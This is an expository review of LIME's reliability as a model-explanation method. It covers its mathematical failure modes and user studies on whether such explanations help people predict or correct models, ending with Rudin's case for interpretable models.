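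The default kernel moves both coefficients to about −17. Adding 18 irrelevant yes-or-no columns widens the kernel and shrinks the coefficients to −1.8. Random variation between runs is then about 1.1 points, so an irrelevant column would often rank above the symptoms that completely determine the prediction.

LIME can also give a large coefficient to a feature that has no effect on the prediction being explained. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 100 for patients who are over 65 and have blood pressure in the top quarter, and 0 for everyone else. A patient aged 70 with blood pressure in the lowest quarter has a predicted risk of 0. Only a change in blood pressure could raise it, since the risk is 0 at every age when blood pressure is low. But with these two columns and the default settings, LIME gives "age > 65" a coefficient of +22 and low blood pressure a coefficient of −11, so it ranks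 the irrelevant feature first.

This happens because some copies have high blood pressure, and among those the risk is higher for people over 65. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that such errors occur with decision trees in general. If the model's output is high in a distant region, and the case shares one feature's range with that region, that feature can get a positive coefficient even if the output is flat around the case. The paper notes that the problem is less visible with many features, because such overlaps are rarer. It suggests using a distance that depends on more than which columns are on or off.

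The result matters for XGBoost because, with enough copies, LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each model. LIME's coefficients for the total score of a thousand trees are therefore the sums of its coefficients for the individual trees, including any errors of this kind that don't cancel out.

### Models that use different features in different regions

Amoukou and Brunel tested how well LIME finds the important features when they differ between regions. Their simplest model has six independent features between −1 and 1. Its output is $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is zero or negative, and $x_3 + x_4$ when $x_6$ is positive. They set aside $x_6$ and checked whether LIME ranked the two features that mattered for each case highest. The other two models are similar but use squares and square roots, or products of features.

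| Method | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| One global ranking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |

The table gives the share of important features that each method found. LIME did about as well as a single global ranking, which is the same for every case and so can't show how one case differs from another.

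Suppose $x_1 = 0.3$, $x_3 = 0.9$ and $x_6 = -0.5$. The output then depends on $x_1$ and not on $x_3$, but with the default settings LIME gives $x_3$ a coefficient of 0.48 and $x_1$ only 0.17. This happens because about 48% of LIME's copies, by weight, have a positive $x_6$, and $x_3$ matters in those copies. The value of $x_3$ also lies in an extreme range, which makes its coefficient larger.

R-LOCO, Amoukou and Brunel's own method, measures how much the error for each case increases without a given feature, groups cases with similar patterns, and averages the results within each group. When the researchers supplied the correct groups, its scores rose to 100%, 100% and 94%. These models suit a method based on regions, and the researchers warn against generalising from them. The comparison is therefore better evidence that LIME is weak on such models than that R-LOCO is better on others.

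They also report that LIME gives importance to features that the model doesn't use anywhere. This importance is probably sampling noise, because *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that under the default settings without feature selection, the coefficient of an unused feature approaches zero as the number of copies grows.

### When a feature in a linear model disappears

LIME can misdescribe even a linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a simplified version of LIME for tabular data and proved that each feature's coefficient is proportional to its slope in the linear model, but that the factor of proportionality differs between features. A feature with a slope of zero still gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise.

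In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's examples, the model has ten features and the output $10x_1 - 10x_2$. It depends equally strongly on $x_1$ and $x_2$, but for the case they explained, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ vanished, although the model was the same. They conclude that users shouldn't attach much importance to the exact values of the coefficients.

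The default version of LIME doesn't have this problem with the kernel width, but its ranges can make a feature disappear. For a linear model with slope $\lambda_j$ on feature $j$, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the coefficient as

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\left(\mu_{\text{own}} - \mu_{\text{others}}\right)$$

where $\mu_{\text{own}}$ is the average value of the feature in the range that contains the case, and $\mu_{\text{others}}$ is the average of the same figure over the other ranges. The coefficient is zero if the two averages are equal, however steep the slope.

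For example, suppose that a model adds one point of risk for each year of age, and that the training patients are spread evenly between 20 and 100. If LIME divides age into four ranges, their average ages are 30, 50, 70 and 90. A patient aged 61 is in the third range, and the other three ranges average 56.7, so the coefficient is $70 - 56.7 = 13.3$. A patient aged 59 is in the second range and has a coefficient of −13.3, although the two patients' predicted risks differ by only two points. With five ranges, both patients are in the middle one, which has an average age of 60, the same as the average of the others. The coefficient is then zero for both patients, so age would appear not to matter.

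The paper confirms this in an experiment with ten features. For a case near the middle of every feature's values, the coefficients were clearly non-zero with four ranges, but nearly all of them disappeared with five. The default of four ranges avoids an exact middle range, but a coefficient can still be zero if the averages are unevenly spaced.

The results for text and images are similar but less detailed. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME's explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees, and leaves more complex models to later work. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for linear models and simple shape detectors. For smooth image models, it finds that LIME's coefficient for a patch of the image is similar to the sum of the integrated gradients of the patch's pixels. Integrated gradients is another explanation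 method, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference image to the actual one. The similarity doesn't prove that either method is right about a complex network.

### Curves and steps

LIME's settings affect whether it can represent a curve. Suppose predicted risk is lowest at a body temperature of 37°C and rises equally on both sides. If the user has turned off the ranges and LIME draws its copies evenly around a patient at 37°C, the best straight line is flat and the coefficient is zero, even though a high or low temperature would be dangerous. Ranges solve this problem because LIME can then compare the normal range with the others and show that it lowers the risk.

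But LIME misses any change in the model's predictions within a range. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that two cases get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, if they fall in the same range on every feature. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 40 for patients aged 66 to 80 and a risk of 80 for older patients. If LIME puts ages 70 and 85 in the same range, its surrogate makes the same prediction for two patients of those ages who are otherwise alike, so it is wrong by at least 20 points for one of them. Narrower ranges would help, but each would contain fewer of the copies.

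However, the linear surrogate may not be the largest source of error. Shrestha and colleagues compared LIME with LEMON and with HF-LIME, their nonlinear version. LEMON keeps a linear surrogate but draws its copies close to the case, and its errors in imitating the model were 47% smaller than LIME's on average. HF-LIME's errors were 32% smaller than LEMON's.

### Copies that no patient could match

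LIME draws each column separately, so its copies ignore any correlation between them. Suppose a clinic's records contain a nurse's note of whether the patient has a fever, and a column for whether the temperature is above 38°C. If the two always agree in the training data, training can't determine what a model should predict when they disagree. Here are three models that make the same predictions for every real patient:

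| Nurse's note | Temperature | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | High | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Fever | Normal | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| No fever | High | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| No fever | Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the coefficients for the note and the temperature are 80 and 0 for model A, 0 and 80 for model B, and −10 and 90 for model C. The first two explanations contain useful information, because model A would fail if the nurse stopped taking notes and model B would fail if the thermometer broke. The negative coefficient for model C is more misleading. A doctor would conclude that the model treats a fever as a sign of lower risk, but it does so only for combinations that never occur.

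Such copies can easily be the majority. If two numeric columns always fall in the same quarter of their values, three out of four random copies put them in different quarters. With three such columns, 15 out of 16 copies don't put all three in the same quarter. The cell size measurements in the breast cancer data come close to always falling in the same quarter.

Shrestha and colleagues mention versions of LIME that make more realistic copies by using the relationships between features. This should stop model C's strange behaviour from affecting the explanation. But if the note and the temperature always changed together, as they do in real patients, LIME's explanation couldn't show which of them the model used. The analyst has to choose between unrealistic copies and explanations that can't separate correlated features.

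### Reasons that LIME can't express

Sometimes the true reason for a prediction isn't one of the parts that LIME can turn off. If a model labels photographs as retro because they are sepia-toned, LIME would still return a ranked list of patches. The top patches might show a hat or an old car, and a reader could easily believe that the model had recognised that object. An analyst could let LIME remove the brown tint too, but would first have to suspect that the tint mattered.

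With text, LIME only deletes words, so it can't show that a model rejected an insurance claim because the letter omitted a date. It also can't separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position, since deleting the word removes both. With tabular data, a model might use the ratio of weight to height, but LIME can only give separate coefficients to a range of weights and a range of heights.

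### Does a good fit show that the explanation is right?

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear explanation may be faithful if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate imitates the model on the perturbed samples, and showing the result to the user. A common measure is $R^2$, weighted by the kernel:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z'_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i) - \bar f\,\big)^2}$$

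The numerator is the surrogate's weighted squared error, and the denominator is the weighted squared error of always predicting $\bar f$, the weighted average of the model's outputs. An $R^2$ of 0 therefore means the surrogate is no better than that constant.

This check catches some of the worst failures. At the default width with two columns, $R^2$ is about 9% for the model in which exactly one symptom is dangerous, and 20% for the patient aged 70 with low blood pressure. Either figure gives a user good reason to ignore the coefficients. For the ordinary fever-and-cough model, $R^2$ is 76%, which gives less reason to doubt them.

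But a high $R^2$ can accompany an explanation that is wrong for the patient. In the earlier example, the drug raises predicted risk by 20 points for patients with kidney disease and lowers it by 40 for everyone else. Suppose half of the training patients take the drug but only 2% have kidney disease. When LIME explains the prediction for a patient who has the disease and takes the drug, very few of the copies it creates have the disease, so the drug's coefficient reflects its effect on everyone else. The surrogate fits the copies well, with an $R^2$ of 94%, but the coefficient is −38 even though the drug raises this patient's predicted risk by 20 points.

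The other weakness is that $R^2$ uses the same artificial copies that LIME used to fit the surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues measured the fit on 50,000 new points near each case. For a simple probabilistic classifier trained on wine data, LIME's typical error in the predicted probability was 0.652 at the default width. A constant prediction of 0.5 would have been better, because it can't be wrong by more than 0.5. A least-squares surrogate with an intercept can hardly do worse than a constant on the copies it was fitted to, so LIME's own $R^2$ would not have revealed this failure.

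A stricter check would be to measure the fit on real cases similar to the one being explained. This would reveal errors that don't show up on the artificial copies, provided there are enough similar cases. There may be none for a patient with a rare combination of conditions.

### How often do explanation methods disagree?

Another possible check is to compare LIME with other methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed. They cared most about which features ranked highest, whether each raised or lowered the prediction, and their order. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable between methods.

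Krishna and colleagues defined measures of agreement to quantify these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that appear in both at the same position. If one method lists fever, cough and age, and another lists cough, fever and rash, the feature agreement is 2/3 and the rank agreement is 0. They also used rank correlation, which is −1 when the two rankings are reversed.

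They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on a model's gradients. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by fitting a weighted sum to altered copies, as LIME does, but it uses different weights and no ranges. The researchers used enough copies for the explanations to settle, so sampling noise was probably not the main cause of the disagreements.

- For a neural network trained on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which have 20 features.
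- For a neural network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.
- For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. But two gradient methods, which score single pixels instead of patches, had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

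The high agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP on images is limited evidence that they describe the model correctly, because they scored the same patches and both work by altering the image. If the model relied on a sepia tint, both would miss it.

Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. Suppose a model's output is $2x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. A method that reports slopes ranks $x_1$ first, because its slope is twice as large. A method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value ranks $x_2$ first, because $x_2$ contributes 5 to the output and $x_1$ contributes only 2. Krishna and colleagues found this kind of division among the gradient methods. Plain gradients agreed with a smoothed version of them, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly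 with each other.

LIME and SHAP can disagree for the same reason, even when both calculations are exact. Here are their results for the patient aged 70 with low blood pressure, if the two features are independent:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP value | Effect of changing only this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age over 65 | +22 | +9 | None |
| Blood pressure in lowest quarter | −11 | −16 | Risk can rise from 0 to 100 |

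LIME ranks age first, while SHAP ranks blood pressure first. SHAP's ranking is better for someone who wants to know what could change this prediction, but SHAP also assigns some importance to age, which could not change it.

Some disagreements between explanations come from how the input is represented. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares KernelSHAP and LIME on the same 120 cases while changing how age is represented. It also reruns both methods with nothing changed to measure how much their results vary by chance, and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Without these controls, a change in the explanation could be due to chance or to a change in the prediction.

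### Can anything show which explanation is right?

There is no general test for whether LIME misdescribes a model. If researchers build a model whose reasons they know, they can compare explanations with those reasons, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with sparse models and Amoukou and Brunel did with regional ones. LIME did very well in the first comparison and badly in the second, so the result depends on the type of model. For a real black box, the true reasons are usually unknown. Krishna and colleagues mention testing an explanation by retraining the model without the features it ranks highest, but outsiders often can't do this.

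Another approach is to replace the highest-ranked features with zeros and measure how much the model's error grows. Amoukou and Brunel did this with XGBoost models. On diabetes data, zeroing R-LOCO's top features increased the error more than zeroing those chosen by the other methods they compared. On California house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but beyond that, a method that looks for regions where explanation methods agree was slightly better. These tests share a weakness with LIME, because a row with zeros may not resemble any real case.

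People often rely on habit when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. Participants chose KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. When they were asked how they resolved disagreements in their own work, 86% of the responses were either arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing what to do.

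Methods with the same weakness can give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote among methods wouldn't solve the problem. A vote also wouldn't protect against deception, because someone can build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on.

Rerunning the model with different values, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, does show how those specific changes affect a prediction. For the patient aged 70, entering a high blood pressure raises the predicted risk to 100, while entering a lower age leaves it unchanged. But this becomes impractical when many features could matter in combination, because 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations.

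## Do LIME's explanations help people judge a model?

LIME's explanations can help people notice that a classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as an e-mail header or the snow behind a wolf. There is less evidence that they help people predict what a model will do. In studies of similar explanations, people often missed subtler problems or accepted wrong predictions more readily.

### Choosing between two classifiers

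The text classifier that relied on e-mail headers had to decide whether a message came from a newsgroup about atheism or one about Christianity. The word "Posting", which comes from the headers, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Deleting the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

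Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to measure how well the classifier would work elsewhere. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the usual test score would choose the original, which was only slightly better than guessing on the web pages.

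The researchers then asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick the classifier that they expected to do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents with explanations of both classifiers side by side, at most six words per explanation. The four groups of 100 workers differed in whether the explanations came from LIME or from the simpler method that removes influential words one at a time, and in whether the documents were random or chosen by SP-LIME's coverage rule.

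Ribeiro and colleagues found that, with LIME and the coverage rule, 89% of the workers picked the cleaned classifier. The other three groups also did well, but LIME beat the simpler method whichever way the researchers chose the documents, and the coverage rule helped a great deal.

Sampling error on the 89% is about six percentage points either way, so these workers were clearly not guessing. But no group saw the documents without explanations, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations added. The documents alone would probably not have been enough, because Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people didn't notice the problem even after looking at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data. The task also required only a comparison, so a worker could choose correctly without realising that the better classifier would misclassify about 31% of the web pages.

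### Improving a classifier by deleting words

In another experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each worker read LIME explanations of ten documents, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers. Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round. Five workers then cleaned each one, which gave 50, and a third round gave 250.

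The workers' deletions made the classifier considerably more accurate on the web pages, even though the workers didn't know the pages existed. The three rounds took an average of 3.6 minutes each, or just under 11 minutes in total. When SP-LIME chose the documents, workers removed about 200 words in total, and the classifier improved more than when the documents were chosen at random. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of those words.

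This is better evidence than the choice between two classifiers, because the researchers measured the result on new data. But it doesn't show that the workers needed LIME. They might have done as well with a plain list of the words that most affected the classifier overall, since words like "nntp" look unrelated to atheism in any such list.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

For the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 training photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

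Twenty-seven graduate students and professors who worked on machine learning or its applications looked at ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

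| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The test had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Both mistakes suggested that the model was using snow, and 12 people had already suspected it, so a few more might have thought of it on a second look. Being asked the same questions again may also have made people think there was something to find. These effects seem unlikely to account for all 13 additional mentions, but the experiment can't show how many were due to LIME.

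The drop in trust is harder to interpret because the participants never judged a good classifier. They were right to trust this one less, but their trust would also have dropped if LIME's explanations simply made people more suspicious of any classifier. The newsgroup test doesn't have this weakness, because general suspicion wouldn't lead people to prefer one classifier to the other.

### Simulated users

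Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with simulated users. In one test, they labelled a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user dropped these features from LIME's weighted sum and rejected the prediction if the sum then gave a different answer. LIME led to better decisions than three alternatives for all four types of classifier, on both book and DVD reviews.

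In the other test, the simulated user chose between two random forests that did equally well on validation data, but one was at least 5% more accurate on the test data. The difference came from ten artificial features that seemed informative during training but were useless in the test data. The simulated user identified the better forest most often with LIME explanations of cases chosen by SP-LIME, especially when it saw only a few cases.

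These simulated users always recognised an untrustworthy feature when it appeared in an explanation. The results therefore show that LIME's lists contain useful information, but not that a person would know how to use it.

### The husky test with control groups

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky test with a stricter design. Participants had to predict the classifier's answers rather than say whether they trusted it. In each of three rounds, they studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones, shown without explanations. The classifier got half of the photographs wrong, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky didn't help participants predict its answers.

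The 242 participants were divided among eight groups. Six groups saw explanations from different methods during the study phase, and one saw none. The eighth saw a dummy map, unrelated to the classifier, that highlighted eye-catching parts of the photograph. This group was included to check whether any highlighting at all would help, for example by making people pay more attention.

The researchers ran the same experiment on two other tasks, with about 240 people each. One classifier distinguished the leaves of two plant families, and the other distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. LIME was not among the six methods. Occlusion, the most similar to LIME, covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad use the network's internal calculations. The table shows the share of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three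 rounds.

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Dummy map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

On wolves and huskies, all three of these methods were significantly better than no explanation, but the dummy map was not. This supports the main conclusion of the 2016 test, because a second look or extra attention cannot explain the gain. The gains were smaller with the leaves, where only SmoothGrad's was statistically significant, and no method helped with the foxes.

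Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A map may highlight the ears of both species without indicating whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. When a map highlights snow, people don't need that detail. In their data, explanations were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. With only three tasks, this explanation is plausible but not established. It would apply equally to LIME's highlighted patches.

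They also compared usefulness with a common automatic measure of fidelity, which is how far the classifier's score falls when the most important pixels are removed. Methods that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and may have been less useful. A method can therefore describe a model accurately without helping people understand it.

### Does LIME help people predict a model's output?

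In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME and four other methods by asking people to predict a model's output. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In one kind of test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the model's answers for the same new cases again. In the other kind, they saw a case with the model's answer and predicted whether the answer would change when the researchers edited the case, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. As in the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues, the researchers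 balanced the cases so that knowing the true answer didn't help.

| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |

The researchers tested ten combinations of method and data, and only LIME on census data produced a clear improvement. Participants made both sets of predictions on the same cases, so practice could have contributed. But two of the other methods improved accuracy on the census data by less than two points under the same conditions, which suggests that practice had little effect. Chance is a more serious concern. If none of the ten combinations had any real effect, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one result as strong as LIME's.

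LIME's explanations may help people more with tabular data than with text. Every person in the census data has an age and an education level, so an explanation of one prediction may help with the next. Film reviews mostly use different words from one another, so learning that "funny" counted in favour of one review doesn't help with a review that lacks the word.

One film review shows how LIME can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When the researchers replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", the rating became negative. LIME's explanation of the original rating included all three words, but each had a weight below 0.04, compared with an intercept of 0.91. Nobody could have guessed from those weights that changing the words would reverse the rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of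 13 responses to this case were correct.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods, 4.8, although it hardly improved participants' accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better on cases whose explanations they had rated highly, so user ratings are a poor way to find out whether an explanation works.

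*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy for explanations that a language model writes of its own answers. In the study, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read GPT-4's explanations of its earlier answers, their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

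Explanations can make people worse at predicting a model's output. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 crowd workers saw images that a classifier had labelled wrongly. They knew the correct label and had to guess which wrong label the classifier had given. On average, those who also saw a visual explanation guessed less accurately than those who didn't.

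### Do data scientists notice less obvious problems?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined an income model trained on altered census data. Six used an additive model, with a curve for each feature, and five used SHAP values for a boosted-tree model. The researchers had prepared six common problems and asked a question about each.

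On average, participants identified only 2.5 of the six, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Ten of them recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names.

For another problem, the researchers treated the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes as missing and replaced them with the average, 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. The charts showed the jump clearly, but only four participants questioned it. One said they were not sure why age 38 had such a strong effect, but that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". This participant used the chart to justify a suspicious result instead of using it to check the model.

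The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and tools. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but they were about as willing to deploy it and no more likely to express suspicion about it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

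The study shows that professionals missed many problems even when they had explanation tools. It doesn't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding problems, because neither part of the study included people who worked without one. The study also left out LIME, because Kaur and colleagues wanted tools that offered both local and global explanations.

### Do explanations help people overrule a model?

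A doctor who uses a model every day has to decide which predictions to follow, since rejecting the model altogether usually isn't an option. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this kind of decision in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's coefficients, while for others the model was a black box.

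In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped on typical apartments, where its predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates.

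The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted $700,000 more for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the coefficients, including the $350,000 per bathroom, corrected the prediction less than people who saw only the model's output, even though the coefficients should have made the mistake easier to spot. A repeat with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

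The other two experiments suggest that people had too much information to notice how odd the apartment was. In one, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model. Those who later saw the coefficients were better at correcting its mistakes than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

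Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested coefficients that described the model exactly, not LIME's explanations. But LIME also presents a prediction as a weighted sum, so it could distract people in the same way. Longer explanations may make this worse. People who saw all eight coefficients had the most trouble guessing the model's predictions, and LIME shows ten features by default for tabular data.

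Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a model's answers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw an explanation of each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong.

Whether this is harmful depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and that people accept 80% of its answers regardless of whether they are correct. People then make 74 correct decisions, 72 by accepting right answers and 2 by rejecting wrong ones. If explanations raise acceptance to 90%, people make 82 correct decisions but accept nine wrong answers instead of eight. The explanations would improve the overall result, but people would catch fewer errors, and catching errors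 is the main reason for having a person check the model.

### Why do the results differ?

The type of flaw seems to matter most. In the newsgroup and husky tests, the explanation showed something that obviously didn't belong, and people needed only common knowledge to recognise it. The apartment model had no such feature. Bathrooms do raise prices, and the model's mistake came from ignoring how they relate to bedrooms. People are unlikely to notice an omission like this from an explanation that lists what the model uses.

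People also seem to judge a model by whether its reasons look sensible. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an experiment on image classification in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations were implausible. This habit helps people spot a bad model that relies on e-mail headers, but it misleads them when a wrong prediction has a reasonable-looking explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, where LIME highlighted the fretboard. They write that such an explanation increases trust despite the error because it shows that the network is not behaving unreasonably. That may be a good reason to trust the network in general, but it doesn't make this prediction more reliable.

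Checking whether an explanation is plausible also doesn't reveal LIME's own errors. For the patient aged 70 with low blood pressure, LIME ranked age first, although changing the age alone could not have affected the prediction. A doctor would hardly object to age as a risk factor, so they would probably miss the mistake. In the 2016 tests with people, the researchers could confirm that LIME correctly pointed to the flaw because they knew what it was.

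Participants' focus may explain some of the remaining differences. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to compare two classifiers, mark bad words or say how a classifier worked, all of which directed attention to the model's reasons. People estimating apartment prices were concentrating on the apartments. But prompting isn't always enough, since Kaur and colleagues asked about every problem they had prepared and participants still missed more than half.

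## Should a black box be explained, or replaced by a model that can be read?

A readable model that predicts about as well as a black box is usually the better choice, and one exists for many tabular datasets. For text, images and systems already in use, there is often no readable substitute, so people have to work with explanations of the black box. Rudin's case for replacement, the best known, concerns high-stakes decisions such as bail, medical treatment and credit.

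### Rudin's argument

An explanation that always matched the model would be the model, so any simpler explanation must differ from it somewhere. Rudin therefore argues that an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and someone facing a single decision can't tell which group their case is in, so they have no good reason to trust the explanation or the black box.

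An explanation can reproduce a model's answers and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a secret tool that American courts use. The linear model relied on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the linear model could imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS doesn't.

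Complicated models also lead to mistakes in use. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record, compared with 5% for a five-term score. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves it out. A readable score would make the omission obvious.

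Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for tables with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list of three rules from the first section was about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better on these data.

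Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect this. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which is called the Rashomon effect, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes a readable one. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and finding the readable model can be computationally hard and require expert knowledge. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could deprive someone of their freedom or harm their health.

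Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task.

### Does an explanation have to match the model everywhere?

The argument about fidelity is strongest against surrogates meant to stand in for the whole model, but it doesn't rule out short statements that are exactly true. In the fever-and-cough model, for example, removing the fever from the patient with both symptoms would lower the predicted risk from 80 to 0. Anyone who can run the model can check this. The statement is much simpler than the model, but it isn't wrong about other patients because it makes no claims about them.

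A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed a model's decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that they would have qualified for a loan with $1,000 less debt. Rudin doubts that such explanations are enough, because the smallest change differs from person to person and the explanation doesn't help anyone combine the model's output with information the model lacks.

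In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends explanations that are not exactly true. Critics say that a method like LIME only rationalises a decision, since its surrogate works differently from the black box and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher replies that scientists gain real understanding from idealised models, which deliberately misrepresent what they describe. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law still helps explain why the pressure in a sealed container of gas rises when it is heated.

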